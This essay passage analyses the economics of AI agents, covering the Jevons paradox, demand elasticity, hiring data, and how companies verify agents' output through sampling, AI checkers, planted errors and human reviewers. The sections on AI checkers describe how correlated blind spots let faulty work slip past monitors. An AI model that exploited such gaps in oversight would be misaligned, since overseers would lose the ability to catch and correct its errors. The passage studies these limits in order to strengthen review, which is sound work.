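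Jevons's best example was Scottish iron. Between 1830 and 1863, ironmakers cut the coal they needed for each ton of iron by more than two thirds, yet they burned ten times as much coal in total. They must therefore have made more than 30 times as much iron. (Railways were spreading in the same years and needed a lot of iron, so efficiency wasn't the only cause.)

A Jevons effect is a rise in the total use of a resource after using it becomes cheaper or more efficient. Whether one happens depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent.

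Suppose the number of tasks worth doing at a cost of *c* each is

*N* = *k* *c*⁻ᵃ

where *k* is a constant. This describes a world with a few very valuable tasks and many more small ones. If *c* falls by 1%, *N* rises by about *a* percent, so *a* is the elasticity. Total spending is the cost of a task times the number of tasks:

*S* = *cN* = *k* *c*¹⁻ᵃ

When the cost falls to a tenth, the number of tasks rises 10ᵃ times and spending becomes 10ᵃ⁻¹ times what it was.

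| Elasticity (*a*) | Number of tasks | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 of the old level |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times the old level |

More work gets done in all three cases, but customers spend more on it only if the elasticity is above 1.

Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity of demand for office work. If Anthropic's preliminary figure of 0.29 is right, a tenfold fall in cost would only double the number of tasks, and spending would fall by about 80%. Actual spending has risen, which suggests a higher elasticity, although better models may also have raised demand.

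The elasticity probably also differs a lot between kinds of work. Clay Wren, a writer quoted in Arachne Mag's *The Jevons Paradox for Intelligence*, accepts that people will want much more software as it gets cheaper, but doubts the same of legal document review, tax preparation or freelance video editing. A household, for example, needs only one tax return a year, even if the price falls.

Arachne Mag replies that firms will offer new products as well as make existing ones more cheaply. The law firm A&O Shearman sells an AI tool for drafting and negotiating contracts that hundreds of firms use, and tax advisers plan to offer detailed forecasts that used to take too much work. These examples are good evidence that customers want more legal and tax services, but weaker evidence about jobs, because a company may buy the drafting tool so it can pay fewer lawyers.

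### Where the extra money goes

Companies can spend more on a kind of work without paying more in wages. Suppose they pay people $50 an hour to do 1,000 two-hour tasks a year. They spend $100,000, all of it on wages. Agents then cut the full cost of a task to $10. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, companies get about 31,600 tasks done and spend $316,000.

How much of that reaches people depends on how much human time each task still needs for instructing the agent and checking its work.

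| Human time per task | Total wages | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes ($5) | $158,000 | $158,000 |
| 3.8 minutes ($3.16) | $100,000 | $216,000 |
| 1.2 minutes ($1) | $32,000 | $285,000 |

If each task takes a person less than about four minutes, total wages fall even though spending more than triples. With an elasticity of 0.5, companies would spend $32,000 in total, so wages would fall by about two thirds even if people received all of it.

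Cheaper computing can increase the share of spending that goes to people. In the contract example with 15% checking, $18 of the $20 the company spent on each contract paid for human time. If computing became free, human time would be the only cost, so every extra dollar the company spent would go to people.

*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes how, when a widely useful input gets cheap, activities that compete with it lose value and activities needed alongside it gain value. The paper puts routine writing and customer-service staffing in the first group and building relationships, good data and oversight in the second. But an activity can move from the second group to the first. For example, checking an agent's work raises demand for people only until another agent can do it well enough.

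Computing already takes a lot of money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

### New tasks for people

People have kept their jobs through two centuries of automation partly because technology gave them new things to do. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model this by treating production as a list of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call displacement. But it also makes products cheaper, so customers buy more of them and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Technology also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage.

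Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987, displacement lowered American demand for labour by about 0.5% a year and new tasks added back nearly the same amount. From 1987 to 2017, displacement lowered demand by 0.7% a year while new tasks added only 0.35%. Over 30 years, that difference adds up to about 10% of the demand for labour. They inferred these effects from changes in labour's share of income within each industry rather than by counting tasks, and other forces can change that share too.

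Their model also explains why a mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one. An agent that does a $100 task for $95 replaces a worker but saves the buyer only $5. One that does it for $5 replaces the same worker but saves the buyer $95, some of which will pay for other people's work.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence of new tasks by comparing successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles to see when each title first appeared. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties, such as wind turbine technician and mental health counsellor, that were not in the 1940 index. New titles appeared more often in occupations where inventions made workers' output more useful, and less often where inventions automated the work.

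The 60% accumulated over 78 years. A job title that first appeared in 2010 would not have helped a typist who lost a job in 1990. Since 1980, new work has appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Before then, much of it was in factory and clerical jobs with middling pay, where more displaced workers could have found work.

### If agents take the new tasks too

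New tasks helped keep people employed in the past because machines couldn't do them at first. Engineers usually had to design a different machine for each task, which could take decades. An AI agent may be able to do a new office task as soon as someone describes it. Directing agents is the obvious candidate for a new job, and developers already describe it as work that exists only because of AI, but Claude Fable 5.2 can already coordinate hundreds of other agents.

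Whether new tasks keep people employed depends partly on how long people do them before machines take over. Suppose technology creates 100 new tasks for people every year, and machines take over each one after 40 years. People will eventually have 4,000 of these tasks at any time. If machines take over after only four years, people will have 400, unless new tasks appear ten times as fast. Retraining would also be much less worthwhile, because someone who started a two-year course when a task first appeared would have only two years to use the training.

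In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages change as machines take over increasingly complex tasks. At one extreme, there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, and wages can keep rising forever. At the other, there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, and wages collapse when machines reach it. Wages can also fall before then if automation moves faster than investment and leaves too many people competing for the remaining work.

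### Will there be more lawyers?

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, expects the number of lawyers, accountants and consultants to grow. In an April 2026 note, he predicted a "Jevons employment effect", which applies Jevons's argument about coal to labour. *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026) summarises the argument that AI makes professional work cheaper, so the market for it grows and the number of firms and workers increases.

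Slok also cites the fall in unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24, from 9.2% in September 2025 to 5.6% in March 2026, which he attributes to recent graduates starting companies. This explanation is hard to believe because the age group has about 15 million workers, so the fall means roughly half a million fewer unemployed people in six months. Angelo adds that even if Slok is right, the boom is in founding companies, not in hiring junior lawyers.

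The history of office automation is also mixed. According to Angelo, cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run. Accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs, and although the accounting industry grew, the growth went to a smaller number of more highly qualified accountants. Industries could therefore grow as Slok expects while many of the people in them still lose their jobs.

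A deeper problem with the coal comparison is that Britain burned more coal because efficient engines still ran on it. If engineers had run them on something else, cheap power would have done little for miners. Slok's argument works when a lawyer uses AI to serve five clients in the time that one used to take, but not when a client asks an agent instead of a lawyer. Cheap advice could still create some legal work, for example when a tenant learns from an agent that they have a case worth taking to court. How much depends on whether the tenant then needs a human lawyer.

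### The case for lasting job loss

The best-known argument that AI differs from earlier automation comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in a January 2026 essay (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why*). Earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, so those people could move to others, but a machine that can do almost any task can do those too. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) also describes AI as a general substitute, and adds that it could bring economic growth on a scale "the modern world hasn't seen". The policy problem would then be how to share the gains, since people who live on wages might receive very little of them.

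Amodei offered one reply in May 2026, when he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. If each task takes a tenth of the human time, companies need the same total hours only if they want ten times as many tasks. In the elasticity model, an elasticity of 0.5 means they would want 3.2 times as many, so hours would fall by 68%. If AI then automated 99% of the job, demand would have to grow to a hundred times its original level to keep hours the same. Once AI can do the whole job, no growth in demand is enough. By June, Amodei was again warning that large and lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

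Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave a different reply in July. He found that unemployment had risen no more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers, and noted that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks in any occupation on the O*NET list. His evidence counts against the early part of Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. But that period runs until 2030, and unemployment figures from 2026 are weak evidence of how more capable agents will affect employment. McCrory accepts that the outcome could be very different if AI automates innovation itself.

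People might keep working even if agents became better at everything, as long as computing stayed scarce. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of the lawyer's time is worth more in court. Similarly, companies would use scarce computing for the most valuable tasks and leave the rest to people. But pay for those jobs could be low. If an agent can do for $5 what takes a person an hour, an employer has little reason to pay the person more than $5 for that hour.

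### Is there enough work for the agents?

Computing may not stay scarce for long. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate of how many agents could run on the hardware produced through 2027. The supply of AI chips depends on a special type of fast memory, so the researchers started with projected shipments of that memory. They calculated how many chips manufacturers could build with it, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

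The hardware could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees if it ran today's best models around the clock. That would take about 33 million to 167 million agents, because each would work 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people working 40 hours each. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents and match the hours of 8 billion workers. By comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers.

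These figures are in hours, and an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's. Agents often work much faster, but their quality varies. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Data centres may also open later than planned. Epoch AI's earlier *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated about 7 million digital workers for companies like OpenAI, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. It counted something slightly different, on older hardware, but the wide range indicates how rough such estimates are.

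Li and Bye leave open whether there will be enough demand. If the leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But for a fifth of the projected hardware to serve paying customers at current prices, revenue would have to be $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion.

If AI companies could supply more of agents' work than customers wanted at current prices, prices would probably fall. Suppose customers would buy $1 trillion of this work at current prices, and AI companies could supply four times as much. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, prices would have to fall by 60% before customers wanted it all, and revenue would rise to $1.6 trillion. With an elasticity of 0.5, prices would have to fall by 94%, and revenue would drop to $250 billion.

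AI companies' investors would lose heavily if demand for work were low. High demand would prevent those losses, but it would be demand for agents' work. Either way, agents' work gets cheaper, which lowers the most anyone will pay a person for the same work.

### Fewer hires at 58 companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including start-ups, manufacturers, law firms and hedge funds. Most uses of AI that interviewees described added value by raising output. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, puts output gains at 55%, cost savings at 19% and direct benefits to employees at 7%. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) reports that about half of the output gains came from speeding up or extending existing work, and the rest from better or new products.

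Two thirds of the companies nevertheless said they were hiring less because of AI. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that most of these companies expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. Only two companies described someone losing a job because AI had eliminated the position.

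A company can produce more while hiring fewer people. To raise output by 20%, it can hire 20% more people, or it can make its existing staff 20% more productive and hire nobody. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent began checking documents against its approval rules. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query the company's databases themselves. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff.

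Jobs that companies never create are as hard to count as work that nobody would have done. One start-up said it would need four times as many employees without AI. But it might never have raised the money to pay them all, so we can't conclude that AI eliminated three quarters of the jobs there. The evidence of lost jobs is stronger at the firm that had already planned to hire document reviewers.

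Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mostly to introduce the tools. This work involves what Acemoglu and Restrepo call new tasks for people, but some of those tasks may disappear once the tools are running.

Contractors seem to have lost more work than employees. Huxiu reports that nine companies cut back on outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. Faisal notes that offshore contractors were especially affected. American employment figures don't include contractors in other countries, so they won't show the full effect of American companies' AI use.

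Anthropic chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy, and all of them were its customers. Managers may also be more comfortable telling an interviewer about jobs they didn't fill than about people they dismissed. Still, Neely reports that the finance chief of the software company ServiceNow, who had good reason to be accurate with investors, likewise told them in October that efficiency gains mean "we're able to not hire as many people".

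### American employment in 2026

The American labour market as a whole looks healthy. According to Lichtenberg, unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Angelo cites a December 2025 report by the investment company Vanguard, which found that jobs and real wages had grown faster in the roughly 100 occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest of the market.

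The figures are worse for people starting their careers. Stanford researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since 2022. In January 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas attributed this mainly to young people failing to get into these occupations, and put the effect on overall unemployment at only about 0.1 percentage points. In March, Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, but they saw tentative signs of slower hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds, TechInformed reports.

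An occupation can grow even as it employs fewer young workers. If 22- to 25-year-olds are 8% of an occupation and their number falls by 13%, total employment falls by about 1%. A 3% rise among other workers would more than offset that. The decline may not show up in unemployment figures either, because a graduate who can't get a job as an analyst may take one in a café. At the end of 2025, 42.5% of recent graduates were underemployed, meaning they worked in jobs that don't usually require a degree. This was the highest rate since 2020.

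AI may not be the main cause of the decline. Arachne Mag attributes it to higher interest rates and a growing number of graduates. The timing partly supports this, since interest rates rose sharply in 2022, when AI agents could do very little office work. Recent graduates have also had higher unemployment than other workers since the pandemic. The Stanford researchers themselves leave open how much of the decline AI caused.

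Companies that use AI heavily have not shrunk so far. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research cites research in which employment at firms that adopted business AI tools grew by 10% over the next two years, with most of the growth at the firms that spent the most on AI per person. Growing firms may be more willing to buy new tools, so AI didn't necessarily cause the growth. But the growth makes it unlikely that early adopters were already replacing their staff on a large scale.

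Some companies blame AI for layoffs. SIEPR reports that economists and industry leaders doubt many of these claims, because some firms hired too many people during the pandemic and others want to free up cash for AI investments. Companies in the second group have moved money from wages to computing, even though no agent has taken over the dismissed employees' tasks.

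## Who checks work that no one has time to read?

Checking agents' work is one of the new jobs that might keep people employed, but agents produce far more work than people can check. Work that nobody did before is especially hard to check. Suppose the company with 10,000 supplier contracts has agents read all of them. For the hundred large ones, it has the lawyer who used to read them, that lawyer's old notes to compare with the agents' notes, and a rough idea of how many bad clauses to expect. For the other 9,900, it has none of these. If the agents report an expensive clause in 2% of the small contracts, nobody at the company knows whether the true figure is 1% or 6%.

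The company can also afford less checking on the small contracts. If the lawyer used to spend three hours, or $300, on a large contract, the company can pay $5 for an agent and $100 for the lawyer to check its work, and still save $195. Reading a small contract is worth only $40 to the company, so after paying for the agent it has at most $35 for checking. That buys 21 minutes of the lawyer's time, but the check takes an hour.

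Often the person who asked for the work can't judge it either, because many people, like Perplexity's customers, use agents outside their main field. Anthropic's Peter McCrory said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can assemble a broad overview of research in minutes, but its value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. He added that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks.

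Some new work is easy to check. Bun's developers could check the translation against the old program and a large set of tests, and people who use a dashboard will notice if it is blank. Even a careless reading of a contract may be better than none, as long as the company doesn't then assume that its contracts are safe.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce has unusually detailed figures on how agents' working hours compare with those of employees. The August ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour, from Wilmers and colleagues, covers the whole company. Among research staff, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the full report. The researchers counted only sessions that employees started themselves and assumed a 40-hour week for each employee. They added together the hours of copies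 working at the same time, so someone who runs twelve copies for two hours adds 24 agent hours.

They also calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
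| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The reading would take non-technical staff as a whole about half the working week, and an engineer would need more hours than a week contains. At three quarters of a word per token, 424 hours of reading is about 8.5 million tokens, which would cost $170 at Opus 5.5's output price.

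Nobody needs to read all of that. Much of it is probably commands, drafts and abandoned attempts, and a manager doesn't read every draft a colleague throws away. But 250 words a minute is a comfortable speed for ordinary prose, and checking a program or a set of accounts takes much longer per word.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, also reports that waiting for human input took up 80% of the time in Claude sessions. An employee with ten sessions open would have, on average, two agents working and eight waiting. Agents use no tokens while they wait, so this may cost the company little, and Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The 80% figure is evidence that people's attention limits how much agents produce, but not that people check the work properly, because an employee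 can end the wait by approving work without reading it.

Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents. One agent sorts the requests that other agents send, and some employees run performance reviews of agents. The share of Claude sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, and Hochstein reports 29% for the infrastructure group. The 22% comes from a program that classified 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, so it is a poor measure of employees' working time, though some accounts describe it that way.

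Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said that Anthropic's study was written from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at the time. Posada also objected that no outside auditor had assessed the study, and Anthropic didn't release the raw data.

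His criticism applies most strongly to the productivity figures, such as the fivefold rise in code changes per engineer since December 2025. Even the finding that human attention is the bottleneck is flattering, since it implies that the agents are good enough that people are the main constraint. The reading times are easier to trust because they depend on token counts and two assumptions that anyone can change. If employees read twice as fast, engineers would still need 212 hours a week for the reading.

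### When does checking stay expensive?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu expect the whole economy to run into the same limit. They argue that unchecked work will accumulate because agents make work cheap to do, while checking it still takes experienced people's time.

Their model has two ingredients, which they call measurable and non-measurable capacity. If the two matter equally, the effective amount of labour is

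*E* = √(*HM*)

where *H* is the time people spend on steering and checking, multiplied by their experience. *M* is the time people spend on measurable tasks plus *sA*, where *A* is the amount of work agents do and *s* is the share of it that people can verify. If *M* grows a hundredfold and *H* stays the same, *E* grows only tenfold. If agents do a hundred times as much work but the verifiable share falls from 50% to 0.5%, *sA* doesn't grow at all.

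Work has become cheaper to carry out as token prices have fallen. Total bills have risen, but the argument still holds as long as the cost of doing a given piece of work falls faster than the cost of checking it.

The claim that checking stays tied to human experience is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count any check a computer can do, such as running a test on a program, as execution instead of verification, so whatever they still call verification must need people. It is more useful to ask how much work is left in that category. For some kinds of work, the amount is shrinking. For example, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found a ninetyfold fall in the price of catching errors, and a computer checked the Riemann proof in half an hour.

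Both examples had a definite right answer. It took an expert to judge whether the supposed errors in astrophysics papers were real. Business work often depends on facts that only a few people know. For example, whether a clause about late deliveries matters depends on what happens in the factory when the part doesn't arrive. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Agents now take on longer jobs, which take longer to check.

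There is much less evidence that bad work is piling up. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* compared code that agents wrote with code that the same employee wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the program, and found that employees were no more likely to delete or reverse the agents' code. The comparison is careful, but employees may have kept the hardest parts for themselves. It also covers only deletions within 90 days, so it would miss faults that take longer to appear. And if employees read agents' code less closely than their own, they will find fewer of its faults and have less reason to delete it.

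The model's assumption that work is worthless if people can't verify it is also too pessimistic. In the contract example with $100 mistakes, the company gained $30 per contract by checking nothing. Leaving work unchecked can be sensible if mistakes are cheap and the company knows roughly how common they are.

It makes less sense for everyone else if other people pay for the mistakes. Suppose the agent reports a breach of contract that never happened, the company withholds payment, and the supplier loses $900. If this happens in 5% of contracts, suppliers lose an average of $45 per contract. The company still gains its $30, so it keeps running the agent, although the two sides together are $15 worse off. If the company had to cover the suppliers' losses, it would leave the contracts unread. Catalini and colleagues call this kind of damage a "Trojan Horse" externality, and it is the most convincing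 part of their argument about accumulation.

### What a clean sample proves

When there is too much work to read, a reviewer can read a random sample. If a share *p* of the work contains a serious error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A reviewer who checks *n* items and finds no serious errors can therefore be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 3/*n*.

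| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Time at 5 minutes each | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours | $2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours | $25,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours | $250,000 |

Ruling out a serious error rate of one in 10,000 or higher would take about 30,000 clean checks, meaning checks that find no serious error, or about 15 months of full-time work for one person. If the reviewer found one error, supporting the same conclusion would take about 47,000 checks in total. Both figures assume that the reviewer never overlooks an error. A reviewer who catches only 70% of errors would need about 43,000 clean checks.

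Sampling is even less help with a small batch. If exactly one of 10,000 contracts contains a disastrous mistake, the lawyer has to read 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Samples are much better at measuring common mistakes. Twenty-five hours of checking can establish that fewer than 1% of the items are wrong, which is good enough for sorting email or drafting product descriptions. If the reviewer chooses the sample after the agent has finished, the agent can't take extra care over the items that people will see. But the result applies only to work like that in the sample. Somebody has to check a new sample if the company starts receiving contracts in another language or switches to a newer model, and AI companies replace their models every few months.

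### When AI checks AI

AI reviewers can read everything, so they seem like a way around the limits of sampling. Suppose agents produce 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are faulty. An AI checker catches 90% of the faulty items and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. People then have to review 2,880 flagged items instead of 100,000. At five minutes each, that takes 240 hours instead of more than 8,300, but 100 faulty items get through.

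A second checker that also misses 10% could reduce the 100 to 10 if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If both checkers miss the same items, all 100 get through. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 55 get through. The benefit of a second checker therefore depends on whether different models make the same mistakes.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. This is a problem for companies that want to use the two best models to check each other, although the researchers mention that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, which would make good models more likely to choose them.

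*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a multiple-choice legal question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. If the company accepted an answer only when all 15 agreed and sent every other question to a lawyer, at most 1.6% of the questions would end in an unnoticed error. The lawyer might get many questions, because a single weak model could cause a disagreement. But comparing the models' answers seems more useful for deciding what people should read than for settling the answer by vote.

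Reviewing is more like marking open-ended work than answering multiple-choice questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised "decision models" at scoring work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they reasoned at greater length. More expensive versions from the same companies had the same problem. But an "error" here means a disagreement with human raters, who sometimes disagreed with each other. Some of the shared errors may come from unclear criteria.

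Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the agent and its checker have the same blind spots. The evidence supports a milder claim, that models share many mistakes but not all of them. A better checker is also valuable even if other models make the same mistakes it still makes. A single checker that misses 1% of faults lets through 10 of every 1,000, the same number as two independent checkers that each miss 10%.

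A checker can also be more independent if it has different information. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends better individual models or grounding, which means giving a model reliable sources to answer from. A checker that looks up the statute can catch an error that every model would make from memory. Similarly, a checker that compares an invoice with the bank record has an advantage over one that only rereads the agent's summary.

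### Sending people to the right place

If people can read only a small part of the work, they should read the part where a check prevents the most damage, which depends on both the likelihood and the cost of a mistake. A payment with a 1% chance of a $100,000 mistake has an expected loss of $1,000. A product description with a 20% chance of a $50 mistake has an expected loss of $10. A person should therefore check the payment first, even though the agent is far more likely to get the description wrong.

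But an AI will often have to estimate the likelihoods, and agents are currently bad at telling people what is urgent. One Anthropic engineer, Hochstein recounts, compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. He thinks the agents can't judge when to interrupt because they lack a good model of what the engineer is doing.

A risk ranking also doesn't protect against mistakes that the ranking system doesn't detect. In the example with 100,000 items, the checker left 97,120 unflagged, and 100 of those were faulty. If people spent another 250 hours checking a random sample of 3,000 unflagged items, they would find about three of the 100 faults. Three faults are enough to show that the checker misses some, but probably too few to show what kind. Companies will still need such samples, because the flagged items alone contain no evidence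 about the rest.

Agents can also save people's time by asking questions before they make a mistake. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of two coding agents working for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and doesn't know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and doesn't know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either answer might already be in the company's files, so each agent can search, ask, or work on the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer.

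In this model, each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because it becomes more likely that the files don't contain the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the files, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance drops to 21%, after two to 14% and after three to 8%. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

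An agent with plenty of other work should sometimes ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply, whereas one with nothing else to do loses less by searching first. The right choice also depends on what other agents need from the same person. Wang and colleagues proved that no rule that ranks agents one at a time is always best, and designed a rule that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, their rule cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules, and came within 0.07% of the best possible result.

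The simulations had only three or four tasks each, and Anthropic's employees often have far more to handle at once. The model also assumes that the agent knows what information it lacks and that the person always answers correctly. A good rule for asking questions would not have helped with the agent that put 64 into Bun as a temporary value and never replaced it. But it can reduce mistakes caused by unclear instructions, which leaves reviewers more time for other mistakes.

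### Reviewers who stop looking

People are worse at finding mistakes when mistakes are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Reading contracts is different from looking at pictures, but if the same pattern holds, better agents will make their reviewers less reliable. If an agent's error rate fell from 50% to 1%, the reviewer's miss rate would rise from 7% to 30%, and the share of all work with an unnoticed error would fall from 3.5% to 0.3%. The company would still be much better off. But errors would fall by a factor of 50 and unnoticed errors by a factor of only about 12, so a manager who assumed that the reviewer still missed only 7% of errors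 would underestimate how many go unnoticed.

Reviewers may also put in less effort because they expect the AI to be right. Athey and colleagues (2020) modelled an organisation that can give the final decision to a person or an AI. If the AI usually decides, the person has less reason to gather information that might change the decision. The organisation can therefore do better by leaving the decision to the person, even when the AI predicts more accurately. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how large the effect is in real offices.

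Programmers seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, which suggests that they hadn't simply become complacent. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. This probably makes better use of their attention, as long as they are watching.

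A company can find out whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting mistakes, as Bianchi and colleagues did to test their AI checker. If a company slips 50 faulty contracts into the pile each month and the lawyer catches 35, it knows that the lawyer misses roughly 30% and can correct its other estimates. Planting mistakes also makes faults less rare, which might keep the lawyer more alert. But planted mistakes take time to prepare, and they test the lawyer only on the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought of.

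### Losing the ability to check

Reviewers need to know how the work is done, and they may forget if they never do it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

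The fall was large and happened within months. The study wasn't a randomised trial, though, so the patients doctors examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. It also concerns a visual skill that doctors use many times a day, and nobody has comparable measurements for lawyers or programmers who supervise agents.

Beginners have more to lose, because they never build the skill in the first place. Experts learn to recognise bad work by spending years on routine tasks, which companies now give to agents. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" and cite Beane (2019), who found that trainee surgeons had to pick up essential skills unofficially after hospitals introduced surgical robots. Beginners also learn from colleagues, and some employees in Anthropic's 2025 survey said they worked with colleagues less as they used AI more.

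Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that juniors fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Hiring managers there say they now put more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise. Hochstein worries that if the software industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones.

The damage would take years to appear. Suppose an industry has 100,000 experienced reviewers, of whom 5% leave each year. If half of all juniors become reviewers after eight years, the industry has to hire 10,000 juniors a year to replace those who leave. If it cuts junior hiring by two thirds, the number of reviewers stays the same for eight years, because juniors hired before the cut are still becoming reviewers. Then it falls and eventually settles at about 33,000. A company can avoid the problem by hiring experienced people from its competitors, so it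 has little reason to train juniors for the industry's sake.

Whether 33,000 reviewers would be too few depends on how good AI checkers are by then. If the checkers keep improving as fast as they did in 2026, the industry may need only a small number of people for the hardest judgements. If the checkers stop improving on work that has no definite right answer, the industry will need more reviewers than before, and training them will take another eight years.

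Catalini and colleagues suggest that companies replace some of the lost experience with deliberate practice, in which trainees work through simulated cases. A law firm could have its trainees read old contracts without an agent and compare their findings with an expert's. Firms already have experts' notes on large contracts, but they would first have to pay an expert to read some of the small ones that nobody used to read.

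## Who can stop agents, and who answers for them?

A faulty note about a supplier contract does no harm until somebody relies on it. But an agent with access to the company's email and bank account could cancel the contract or withhold payment before anyone reads the note. Checking finished work can't prevent that, so the company also has to limit what its agents can do and be able to stop them. If both safeguards fail, someone has to pay for the damage.

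### A deleted database

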